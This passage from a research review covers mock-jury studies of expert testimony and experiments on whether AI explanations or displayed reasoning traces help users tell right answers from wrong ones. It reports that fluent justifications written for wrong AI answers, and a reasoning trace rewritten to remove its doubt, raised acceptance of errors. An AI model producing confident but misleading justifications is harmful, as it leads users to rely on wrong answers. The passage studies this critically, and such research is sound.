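
The skeptical jurors believe flawed testimony less often, but they also reject sound testimony more often, and they end up wrong more often than before. Counting only the cases with flawed testimony would make their judgment appear to have improved. This pattern is the reverse of Display A in the earlier example. An AI system that shows arguments both for and against its answer could produce the same pattern as the jurors' in its users.

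Kovera reports one exception, a 2015 experiment with Angela Jones in which the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws in the other side's study and how they undermined its conclusion. These jurors became better at judging the evidence. The demonstration let them follow the criticism themselves instead of having to guess which expert was right, as they would if the experts had simply disagreed.

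Experiments on forensic evidence are more encouraging about opposing experts. CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2021), from a US research center on forensic statistics, summarizes a study of about 1,000 people by Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett. A defense expert could cancel out the prosecution's fingerprint evidence by testifying that the print was too poor to judge, or that it ruled the defendant out. As Hans recounts, testimony about the method and its substantial error rates worked less well. In a 2024 study of firearms evidence, however, a defense witness reduced the impact of the prosecution's examiner by describing research on the limits of the technique. These findings show how much less weight jurors gave the prosecution's evidence, which is an improvement only if that evidence was weak.

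People's own views can also override the quality of an explanation. Hans describes an experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read detailed accounts of two studies, one finding that executions deter crime and one finding that they don't. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing. Reading both studies moved the two sides further apart, even though everyone had the same information about the methods.

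### What cross-examination can bring out

Cross-examination has a similarly mixed record. In Kovera's review, well-informed questioning helped mock jurors recognize that a study had no control group, but not that research failed to measure what it claimed to or that a psychological test gave unreliable results. A missing control group may be easier to explain in a few questions.

Questions about an expert's subjectivity and possible bias can also affect how jurors judge testimony. In *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations*, Thompson reports that mock jurors found a forensic dentist less credible, and were less likely to convict, when he admitted that his interpretation was subjective or that he had seen irrelevant information about the case that might have biased him. Forensic scientists could avoid the second criticism by working without access to such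 information, so this kind of questioning gives them a reason to improve their procedures as well as their explanations.

In *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony* (Garrett, Scurich and Crozier, 2020), neither cross-examination nor most of the more cautious wordings of the examiner's testimony affected guilty verdicts. Only the weakest wording, that the examiner "cannot exclude the defendant's gun", reduced them.

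### Warnings about error, and explanations that may soften them

Some of these experiments tested a simpler remedy, telling jurors that the expert could be wrong. McQuiston-Surrett and Saks (2009), in *The Testimony of Forensic Identification Science*, gave people a summary of a murder case that depended on a microscopic hair comparison. Stating the limitations of forensic science, either in cross-examination or in the judge's instructions, had no appreciable effect. Jonathan Koehler's 2011 study of shoeprint evidence also found no effect when a lawyer brought out the risk of error in cross-examination, but the expert was less persuasive when he volunteered the risk himself.

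Garrett and Mitchell (2013) found a much larger effect in *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence*. In their first study, 1,252 people recruited online read about a masked man who robbed a convenience store and a suspect police arrested nearby. One group received no further information, and the other 15 each read a different version of a fingerprint examiner's testimony. Everyone then rated the suspect's guilt from 1 (definitely not the robber) to 7 (definitely the robber).

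Stronger claims didn't persuade people more. The average rating was about 4.4 whether people read a simple statement that the prints matched or an elaborate statement of certainty, such as one that put the chance of two people sharing a fingerprint at one in 10 to the 86th power. But when the examiner conceded that the print could have come from someone else, the rating fell to 3.5, which was not statistically different from the 3.2 in the group that read about no fingerprint evidence. *Certainty & Uncertainty in Reporting Fingerprint Evidence* reports that in another experiment, a more cautious conclusion also lowered the weight people gave the evidence, and very strong language did not raise it.

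The second study, with 689 Americans, is more relevant to displayed reasoning because some participants also heard how fingerprint comparison works. The examiner explained that prints are permanent, that an examiner checks whether a print is clear enough to use and compares it side by side with the suspect's, and that a second examiner verifies any match. In some versions the examiner then dismissed the risk of error as "infinitesimal". In others he acknowledged that examiners sometimes make mistakes and that this match might be wrong.

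| Average guilt rating (1 to 7) | Method not explained | Method explained |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner dismissed the risk of error | 5.45 | 5.38 |
| Examiner acknowledged the risk of error | 4.78 | 5.05 |

Acknowledging error lowered the rating by about 0.67 points when nobody had explained the method, and by about half as much when the examiner had. Garrett and Mitchell report that information about the method reduces the effect of admitting error. But the p-value for this result was 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so it is better treated as a possibility that needs retesting.

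If this finding holds up, it is a bad sign for displayed reasoning. The explanation given to jurors laid out a series of sensible steps but did not include how often the procedure produces wrong matches. The steps may have reassured people enough to weaken the effect of an accurate warning. A chatbot also pairs orderly steps with a warning when it shows its reasoning above a notice that it can make mistakes.

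Garrett and Mitchell suggest that the warning worked here and not for hairs because of what people already believed. More than nine in ten of their participants thought that every person's fingerprints are unique, so hearing an examiner admit to mistakes contradicted their view of the technique. Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, found some support for this with 897 mock jurors. The odds of a guilty vote were about seven times higher with fingerprint evidence than with voice comparison, a newer technique that people trusted less. Giving jurors an error rate reduced guilty votes for fingerprints but not for voices. By the same logic, a standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes will have little effect on users who already assume that it can.

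### Track records

A test score can separate good experts from bad ones, whereas a general admission that experts make mistakes applies equally to both. Fingerprint examiners regularly take proficiency tests, in which they compare prints whose true source the testers know. In *The impact of proficiency testing information and error aversions*, Mitchell and Garrett (2019) told mock jurors how an examiner had done on such a test. The sample was nationally representative and had more than 1,400 people, according to the University of Virginia School of Law, where both authors then worked.

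Jurors gave the examiner's opinion less weight when the examiner's proficiency score was lower, and this affected their view of the defendant's guilt. Jurors who heard nothing about proficiency treated the examiner much like a highly proficient one. Leaving out an expert's record therefore benefits the experts with the worst records, because jurors assume they are good.

It also made no difference to the jurors whether the examiner's errors were false matches, missed matches or a mixture. The type of error matters because a declared match is entirely believable from an examiner who sometimes misses matches but never declares false ones, but not from one with the same overall score who often declares false matches. The jurors seem to have read the score as a general grade, without considering what it implied for the conclusion in front of them. A chatbot's overall accuracy could mislead users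 in the same way if they ask a type of question that the system often gets wrong.

Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett (2020), in *Juror appraisals of forensic evidence*, extended this work with two experiments on blind testing, in which examiners don't know that they are being tested. In the first, 1,398 people read a trial transcript in which the main evidence was either a bite mark on the victim's arm or a fingerprint on a robber's gun. Depending on the version, the examiner had made no mistakes in the past year's blind tests, had made six, claimed to be highly proficient without offering proof, or didn't mention proficiency. Participants convicted less often when the examiner had made six mistakes than when the examiner didn't mention proficiency. They convicted no more often when the examiner had a perfect record, which fits the earlier finding that jurors assume examiners are good.

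A second experiment, with 1,420 people, added cross-examination for some of them. Cross-examination significantly reduced guilty votes when the examiner had a poor record, while the examiner with a perfect record held up better under questioning than the others. Cross-examination had no effect in the firearms study and uneven results in Kovera's, but here it helped jurors distinguish a stronger witness from a weaker one once the lawyer had a fact to ask about.

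Still, according to a summary in CSAFE's *Juror Appraisals of Forensic Science Evidence* (2020), 65 percent of participants in the first study and 71 percent in the second voted to convict when the examiner had a poor record. The scores changed participants' opinions of the examiner but not of the technique. That is a serious limit for bite marks, where the main doubt is whether anyone can reliably identify a person this way. Laboratories could also gain an advantage by disclosing only good scores, according to the summary.

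Jurors can use the probabilities that examiners attach to a match only roughly. In Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich (2018), *Comparing Categorical and Probabilistic Fingerprint Evidence*, people gave less weight to a match when the examiner gave a weaker probability, but otherwise hardly distinguished between probabilities.

Together with the 2013 study, these results suggest that track records help jurors more than descriptions of method. Describing how examiners compare prints had no clear effect of its own on the ratings, and may have weakened the effect of a warning. A proficiency score moved people in the right direction, at least when it was low. This comparison is indirect because it draws on separate experiments with different cases and questions. A description of method could also help more if it showed jurors how to check the examiner's conclusion, as the visual demonstration did in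 Jones and Kovera's experiment.

### Irrelevant detail that makes explanations more satisfying

Laboratory studies outside the courtroom have tested the effect of adding scientific detail that explains nothing to an explanation. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, such as the tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact that we know ourselves. Each description came with either a good explanation or a circular one that only restated the finding. Half of the explanations also mentioned brain scans or brain regions, which added nothing to the logic.

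The 81 participants without training in neuroscience rated each explanation from −3 (very unsatisfying) to +3 (very satisfying):

| | Good explanation | Circular explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without neuroscience | 0.86 | −0.73 | 1.59 |
| With irrelevant neuroscience | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.74 |

Without the neuroscience, people could tell the good explanations from the circular ones quite well. Adding it hardly changed their opinion of the good explanations but made the circular ones much more acceptable, which cut the difference between the two by more than half. The neuroscience made people's judgment worse, whereas Display A only failed to improve it. Students who had taken a course in cognitive neuroscience were still susceptible, but experts were not.

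Later work has confirmed that superfluous neuroscience makes explanations more persuasive, but not that bad explanations benefit most. In four experiments with 385 students, Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) found that it improved ratings of good and circular explanations alike. Adding a picture of a brain scan had no further effect.

In 2008, David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that readers found a science article more credible when a brain image accompanied it. Robert Michael and colleagues (2013) repeated the study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and, after combining their data with the original, concluded that the image had little or no influence. Nicholas Schweitzer and colleagues (2011) had reached a similar result with 1,476 mock jurors, whose verdicts were the same with or without brain images alongside the expert's neuroscience testimony.

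The remaining effect comes from words and is modest. It concerns how satisfying people find an explanation, not whether they act on it. But the experiments do isolate a risk that applies to reasoning traces, which can contain a lot of technical detail that doesn't support the answer.

### What real jurors do

Studies of actual juries show jurors working harder to assess experts than most of these experiments suggest. Sanja Kutnjak Ivković and Valerie Hans (2003) interviewed 55 jurors from seven civil trials about the experts they had heard. The jurors talked about credentials, motives and manner, but they also weighed the testimony itself, including whether it was complete and consistent.

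Recordings of jury deliberations are rare, but unlike interviews, they don't depend on jurors' accounts of their own thinking. Shari Seidman Diamond and colleagues had permission to videotape the deliberations of 50 civil juries for the Arizona Jury Project. Arizona also lets jurors submit questions to witnesses. Hans reports that jurors in these trials asked experts 257 questions, of which only 5.8 percent concerned credentials or experience. A third were about causes, and others were about the basis for the expert's conclusions. During deliberations, jurors tried to work out whether the experts were right. Those who understood the evidence best helped the others and tended to have the most influence.

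These findings are in some tension with the experiment in Princeton, where people seemed to fall back on credentials. This may be partly because lawyers questioned the experts in the real trials, and jurors could ask about whatever they hadn't understood. The two kinds of study also measure different things. A recording shows what jurors discussed, but jurors can examine testimony closely and still miss the flaw in it, and usually nobody knows for certain what the right verdict was.

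Researchers usually can't check a verdict against a known correct answer, so they have compared juries with judges. In the best-known study, published in 1966, the trial judge would have reached the same verdict as the jury in 78 percent of cases. Later studies also found substantial agreement, and judges and juries disagreed no more often in complex trials than in simple ones. If the science confused jurors, one would expect more disagreement in complex trials, unless it confused judges too. Hans cites a finding that only about 7 percent of federal judges majored in science or technology.

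Richard Lempert examined accounts of 13 complex trials, on subjects such as trade secrets in chemistry and polluted groundwater. He thought 11 of the verdicts were highly or moderately defensible. In one asbestos trial he describes, some plaintiffs were much sicker than others. An expert testified that their lung disease gets worse over time, but the defense never called a witness to explain that its course varies. The jurors understood the testimony they heard, but without that fact they mistakenly awarded damages as if every plaintiff would become as ill as the sickest.

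Discussion can correct some misunderstandings. Hans and colleagues showed mock jurors a trial in which experts disagreed about mitochondrial DNA evidence, which laboratories can extract from hair, and tested their knowledge before and after they deliberated. Jurors with less formal education knew less at the start and gained the most from the discussion. Notebooks containing the experts' slides and a glossary also improved understanding, as did a checklist that guided jurors through the decision. Taking notes and asking questions made no difference in this experiment, perhaps because the trial lasted only an hour.

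Most of the experiments don't reproduce trial conditions. Garrett and Mitchell's participants earned 25 or 50 cents for reading a few paragraphs alone. They saw no witness, heard no lawyer's argument and didn't have to reach a verdict. A written case of this kind can show that one version of the testimony persuades people more than another, but not how often real juries would convict or whether the difference would persist through a week of other evidence and an afternoon of deliberation.

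Some of these weaknesses matter less for chatbot users. A user usually reads a few paragraphs of text alone and can't consult a fellow juror who knows some chemistry, which makes the user more like Garrett and Mitchell's participants than like a juror in Arizona. Users have more at stake than 50 cents, so they may read more carefully than those participants. But they may read less carefully than a juror, who hears one case and knows it is serious, because they may ask a chatbot dozens of questions in a week.

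## Experiments with explanations written to justify an AI answer

Experiments on AI explanations resemble the mock jury studies, with an AI system in the expert's place. Researchers show people an answer with or without an explanation and record whether they accept the answer. Unlike jury researchers, they can choose questions with known answers and count how often people accept right and wrong advice. Most of the explanations are produced after the answer to justify it, and some support answers the researchers knew to be wrong. The results are therefore a better guide to what happens when a user asks a chatbot "why?" than to the effect of showing a reasoning trace.

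### Explanations that made people agree more

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found a weakness in early studies that seemed to show AI explanations improve people's decisions. In the studies they reviewed, the AI was much better at the task than the people it advised. In one, people working alone told fake hotel reviews from real ones with 51 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for people who saw the AI's advice and explanations and 87 percent for the AI itself. The explanations could have helped simply by making people agree with the AI more often, and using the AI alone would have been more accurate still.

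Bansal and colleagues used an AI that was about as accurate as its users. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was correct on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions. One group worked alone, and the others saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some of them also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in a review or a short argument for an LSAT answer. The arguments for right answers came from a test preparation book, and the researchers wrote the arguments for wrong answers in the same style.

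On beer reviews, people scored 82 percent alone and 89 percent with the AI's answer and confidence, which was also more than the AI scored alone. When an explanation was added, they scored 88 percent. On both beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out, as with Display A in the earlier example.

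To prevent this, one version also gave reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with answers the AI was unsure of, but their accuracy did not improve, perhaps because those who doubted an answer still didn't know the right one. Still, on the LSAT, 63 percent of people who used this version called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 45 percent of those who saw only the answer and confidence.

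Book reviews were an exception, because explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by about 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone could spot the AI's errors on these reviews, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that seeing such obvious mistakes taught people to rely on the AI less. Participants also learned after each review whether they had been right, which chatbot users rarely do.

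### Whether a reader can check the answer

Fok and Weld, who had both worked on Bansal's study, proposed a general reason for such results. In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), they argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. Suppose an AI reports that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI draws the path, the person can quickly follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Highlighted words in a review don't allow this kind of check. Fok and Weld made up a film review that praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. An AI that wrongly labels the review positive can highlight the praise, and a reader who looks only at the highlights will agree.

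This is close to Lord Cooper's demand in *Davie* that experts provide the means to test their conclusions. It also makes faithfulness, meaning how far an explanation reflects what determined the answer, largely irrelevant to a single decision, because a justification written afterwards is good enough if the reader can check it.

Checking an explanation doesn't always show whether the answer is right. A path that crosses a wall is invalid, but the maze may still have a valid one. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit is little help. Fok and Weld conjecture that people would do better if they saw the shortest path to each exit. The earlier argument for 7 as a greatest common divisor has the same weakness, because it doesn't rule out a larger common divisor. Readers also need enough knowledge to recognize a correct solution, and non-expert users often lack it.

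Fok and Weld applied their idea to 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of them, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation did better than either alone too. The match is impressive, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were known, and knowing that an explanation helped makes it easier to judge it checkable.

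They also question whether following a wrong answer is always a mistake, since a person who is right 60 percent of the time should defer to an AI that is right 99.999 percent of the time. But a company that displays reasoning to help users catch the AI's rare errors still needs to know whether users catch them.

### What checking costs

Even when people can check an explanation, doing so may not be worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits and a simulated AI that picked the correct exit 80 percent of the time.

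In the first experiment, 340 people saw the AI's choice of exit, and half of them also saw its path drawn on the maze. The drawn path clearly reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. Small mazes were so easy that the path saved people little work.

The next experiment replaced the line with written directions ("left, up, right" and so on). These contained the same information, but people who saw them accepted wrong answers about as often as people who had no explanation. In a third version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version. People also relied less on wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

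These experiments are the best evidence for the checkability account, because Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately varied how much effort checking took and predicted most of the effects in advance. But mazes are an unusually favorable case, because every wrong answer came with a path that crossed a wall, an error anyone can see. A chatbot's justification for a wrong answer may contain no visible error, or one that the user lacks the knowledge to spot. Its steps also come as text, and text explanations didn't help in these experiments.

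### Explanations and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations with source links, which give readers another way to check an answer. In the experiment, 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta was right half the time, but participants didn't know this. The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong.

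| Shown with Theta's answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Discrimination (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

The negative figures come from how Kim and colleagues chose their questions. They kept only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible than the right ones.

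Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, which slightly improved discrimination between the two, but the researchers did not report that difference as significant. Asked to rate from 1 to 7 how well Theta had justified its answer, people gave explanations of right answers an average of 5.52 and explanations of wrong ones 5.51. Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was right and gave no sources, 71 percent of people who saw only the answer wrote one, compared with 28 percent of those who also saw an explanation.

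When people saw sources alone, they followed more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But when they saw an explanation as well as the sources, they followed wrong answers almost as often as when they saw neither. A company that adds a fluent justification to a well-sourced answer could lose much of the benefit of the sources.

Most people (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but didn't click. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The links in this experiment were also real and relevant, which is not always true of the sources that chatbots cite.

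Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Even when the explanation contradicted itself, people followed the wrong answer 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent when the explanation was consistent. The difference may partly reflect the three questions involved. Participants earned a fixed fee whether or not they were right, so they had little reason to check the explanations carefully.

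A smaller study by the same researchers suggests that follow-up questions don't solve the problem. Sixteen people used ChatGPT freely to answer factual and mathematical questions. Its first answer was wrong 13 times, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of those cases. The researchers then suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. People gave the same final answer as before in 44 of 47 attempts.

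### Length and persuasion

People may also take a longer explanation to be a better one. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), 301 participants read language models' explanations for their answers to trivia or academic multiple-choice questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Participants could not have answered most of the questions without help. With ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

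Steyvers and colleagues also varied how certain the explanations sounded. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers before it chooses one, and these partly indicate whether its answer is right. When the wording matched those probabilities, so that explanations for low-probability answers sounded doubtful, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers based this result on responses they had already collected and did not test the matched wording on new participants. They also chose questions that the models often got wrong, with accuracy between 50 and 63 percent, and a more accurate chatbot would sound doubtful less often.

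Deliberately persuasive wording had less effect than one might expect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, May 2026) reports an experiment in which 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Each person saw a table of facts, such as the student's absences and hours of study, and a prediction from GPT-4o. One group saw no explanation. The other three saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, which appeared word by word as in a chatbot.

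None of the explanations changed accuracy significantly. People followed the AI more often when they saw explanations, but only the neutral version produced a significant increase over the prediction alone. Reliance leveled off with the extreme version, although Marusich and colleagues had expected it to rise with persuasiveness. The exaggerated language may have put people off. Similarly, mock jurors found fingerprint examiners' grand claims of certainty no more persuasive than a simple statement of a match. A calm, plausible explanation may therefore persuade people more than an exaggerated one.

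In an unplanned analysis, the researchers looked at right and wrong predictions separately. Much of the extra reliance seemed to come from cases in which the AI was wrong, so people became worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. That result needs confirmation, but the unchanged accuracy is consistent with the checkability account, because no argument about a student's study habits lets a reader verify whether the student passed.

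### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested explanations on two very different tasks and got opposite results.

The visual task used RAVEN puzzles, in which a person works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and chooses the missing panel from eight options. In the first of three experiments, 27 people answered each puzzle on their own, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either text from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the image regions that had influenced a different model.

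| | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but they became more confident only after they read the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. Everyone went through the same stages, so differences between groups can't explain this, though some of the extra confidence could come from seeing the puzzle a third time.

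The second experiment divided 100 people into five groups. One group worked alone, and the other four saw the AI's answer by itself, with a written explanation, with a heatmap, or with a probability for each option. The AI was right about six of each person's ten puzzles. People working alone scored 24.6 percent, and the groups with AI help scored between 53.5 and 60.5 percent, with no significant differences among them. People who saw written explanations corrected 16.2 percent of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5 percent for those who saw probabilities. But this difference could be due to chance, and the groups had different selections of puzzles and different AI models.

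In the third experiment, 80 people in groups of 20 saw answers to LSAT questions from ChatGPT-5, which again answered about six in ten questions correctly. "Corrected" here means that a person rejected a wrong AI answer and chose the right one.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Followed right AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
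| Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations helped people follow its right answers and correct its wrong ones. Only the group that saw them did better than the AI itself. This is the strongest result in favor of explanations in these experiments. Display A cannot explain it, because a display that only made people agree more would have reduced corrections.

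Each group answered 200 questions, and the explanations raised the number of correct answers from 97 to 145. Of the 48 extra correct answers, 32 came from following the AI when it was right and 16 from correcting it when it was wrong. People who saw only the AI's answer did worse than if they had always accepted it, which would have given them a score of 60 percent. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect greater willingness to take good advice.

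The evidence on corrections is also thinner than the evidence on accuracy. Each person saw only four wrong answers, and the increase from 27.5 to 47.5 percent is a rise from 22 to 38 corrections out of 80 chances. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for corrections as for accuracy, which looks like a copying error. A simple comparison of 22 and 38 gives a p-value of about 0.01, but it treats one person's four answers as if they came from four people, so the correct p-value is probably higher. The participants were STEM students, who may be better than most people at following a logical argument, and even with the explanations they left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

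An earlier version of the paper, titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, was more pessimistic, emphasizing that explanations can increase confidence and reliance without improving decisions, and can sometimes make decisions worse. The current version removes "paradox" from the title, makes clear that the differences among the displays for visual puzzles were not significant, and concludes that the best form of support depends on the task. This milder conclusion fits the evidence better, since the LSAT results already contradicted the general claim in the earlier title.

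### Probabilities in place of reasons

A product could also show how likely its answer is to be right. Bansal and colleagues found that adding explanations to this probability had no benefit. In the visual puzzles, the group that saw probabilities had the highest average score, but on the LSAT, people who saw probabilities did no better than people who saw only the answer.

Probabilities can only help if they are lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Bansal and colleagues adjusted their AI's confidence on the reviews to match how often it was right. In the LSAT experiment, ChatGPT-5 simply wrote a probability for each option when asked. According to the earlier version of Cohen's paper, the model often gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether or not it was correct.

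People may also make poor use of good probabilities. For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues tested a simple rule that accepted the AI's answer if its top probability was more than 10 percentage points above the next one, and otherwise kept the person's answer. The 20 people who saw the probabilities scored 60.5 percent. Applied to the same probabilities and the same people's answers, the rule would have scored 69.5 percent. Mock jurors had similar trouble with fingerprint examiners' probabilities.

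### Where the checkability account falls short

The LSAT results are a problem for Fok and Weld's account. They classified the written arguments in Bansal's LSAT experiment as not allowing verification, and those arguments didn't help. But Cohen and colleagues used short written explanations with the same kind of question and found a large improvement. The type of task and the form of the explanation therefore aren't enough to tell whether people can check the answer.

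The content of the explanations may account for the difference. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on how each answer option related to the question, and showed people the output unedited. Bansal's explanations argued for an option as if it were right. Fok and Weld suggested comparing all the options for the maze with three exits. Such a comparison could show a reader that a rejected option fits better than the chosen one. But one version of Bansal's LSAT display gave arguments for the two most likely options and did not improve accuracy. Two opposing arguments may only create doubt, as opposing experts did among mock jurors. Nobody has yet compared ChatGPT-5's explanations of one option with its explanations of all of them, so the effect of content remains a guess. The students' reasoning ability or the newer model could also explain the difference.

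The visual puzzles raise a different problem for this account, because a rule such as "each row adds one circle" should be easy to check against the grid, yet the written explanations didn't help. The earlier version of Cohen's paper suggests that turning sentences into shapes takes too much mental effort, which would also explain why written directions failed in the mazes. That is plausible, but it lets the account fit either outcome, because whenever an explanation doesn't help, one can say that checking it took too much effort.

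Kim's results suggest that sources may help even when people don't check them. When Theta was wrong, people who had links but ignored them gave the right answer 24 percent of the time, compared with 19.5 percent for people who had no links. The comparison is rough because people chose whether to click. But some participants said that an answer without sources made them suspicious, so they considered whether an answer had links as well as what the links contained.

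The account also doesn't predict what happens when people can't check an explanation. Such explanations led people to follow more wrong answers in Bansal's LSAT experiment, but written maze directions did not, and an extremely persuasive tone increased reliance less than a neutral one. Explaining these differences requires a separate theory of what makes an unchecked explanation convincing. To test the account itself, researchers would need to measure how quickly and how often people find planted errors in each kind of explanation, then use those measurements to predict, before running the experiment, which displays will improve decisions.

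## Experiments that show users the model's own reasoning

Unlike a post-hoc explanation, a reasoning trace can contain hesitation and abandoned attempts, which might warn a reader that the answer is wrong. Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested displays based on a model's reasoning. Of the roughly 1,430 participants, only about 200 saw a raw trace. The others saw a shortened or rewritten version, an explanation from another model, or just the answer.

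### When the user knows something the AI doesn't

Users often know something relevant that they haven't told the AI. For example, someone asking about two medicines may not think to mention a kidney condition. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether displayed reasoning makes people less likely to use such knowledge.

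In one experiment, 752 people recruited online acted as hiring managers. Each job candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula that weighted these ratings by 1, 1.2 and 1.5 determined which candidates participants should hire, and participants had to infer it from ten past decisions. For the first 20 candidates, both the participants and the AI saw only education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. Participants decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and then decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision but never learned which ones were correct.

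One group saw only a spinner and the words "AI is thinking" before the recommendation. The second group read a paragraph of reasoning, and the third read about three paragraphs.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, both having the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, participant having the extra fact | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
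| Accuracy gained from the extra fact (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Chen and colleagues call the increase in agreement a rise in trust, although agreement measures reliance. When participants had the extra fact, one paragraph of reasoning and three paragraphs both clearly raised agreement, by about the same amount. With three paragraphs, people's accuracy gain from the extra fact also fell, from 18.2 points to 15.0.

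These shifts are small. Each person judged 20 candidates with the extra fact, so the increase in agreement from 77.3 to 81.7 percent is less than one decision per person, and the lost accuracy is about two thirds of a decision. But people and the AI would have agreed about most candidates anyway, and the cases that matter are their disagreements. Extensive reasoning reduced these by about a fifth, from 22.7 to 18.3 percent of decisions.

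The lost accuracy is harder to interpret than the change in agreement because it compares how much each group's accuracy changed between the two halves of the experiment. According to Chen and colleagues, reasoning modestly improved accuracy with the first 20 candidates, when the AI was better at the task than the participants, so people who saw reasoning had less to gain later. Suppose extensive reasoning raised accuracy by 1.2 points in the first half and lowered it by 2 points in the second. The gain between the halves would shrink by 3.2 points, although reasoning lowered accuracy by only 2 points when people had the extra fact.

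Overall agreement also combines right and wrong recommendations, so it can't show whether people's ability to tell them apart changed. Marusich and colleagues separated the two in their experiment with persuasive explanations, and much of the extra reliance seemed to come from people following wrong predictions. The same may have happened with the hiring decisions, but the published agreement rates aren't enough to confirm it.

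Participants read a rewritten version of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, because the raw trace was far too long for the experiment. The researchers had a model do the rewriting, and the result sounded like someone thinking but with most of the doubt removed. For the extensive version, they asked for three reasons that "support the final decision", in the first person, as if the writer were "figuring things out in the moment". For the brief version, they ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide".

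In one example, the AI recommended rejecting a candidate with a 1 for education and a 3 for experience. The brief reasoning correctly noted that the company had rejected someone with the same experience and a 4 for education. But the company had also hired someone with a 4 for education and only a 2 for experience, and it had hired one of two candidates with identical ratings and rejected the other. Something besides education and experience must have mattered, which participants needed to remember. The brief text mentioned none of this. The extensive text did mention the less experienced hire, but only as another profile the candidate didn't fit.

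A raw trace might have made the contradictions easier or harder to notice. Chen and colleagues did show that a tidy, one-sided account in the style of a trace makes people slightly less willing to overrule an AI, even when they know it lacks an important fact. Unlike chatbot users, participants could not give the AI that fact. The researchers suggest testing systems that let users interrupt the reasoning to ask whether the AI has considered something they know.

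### More trust but no better scores

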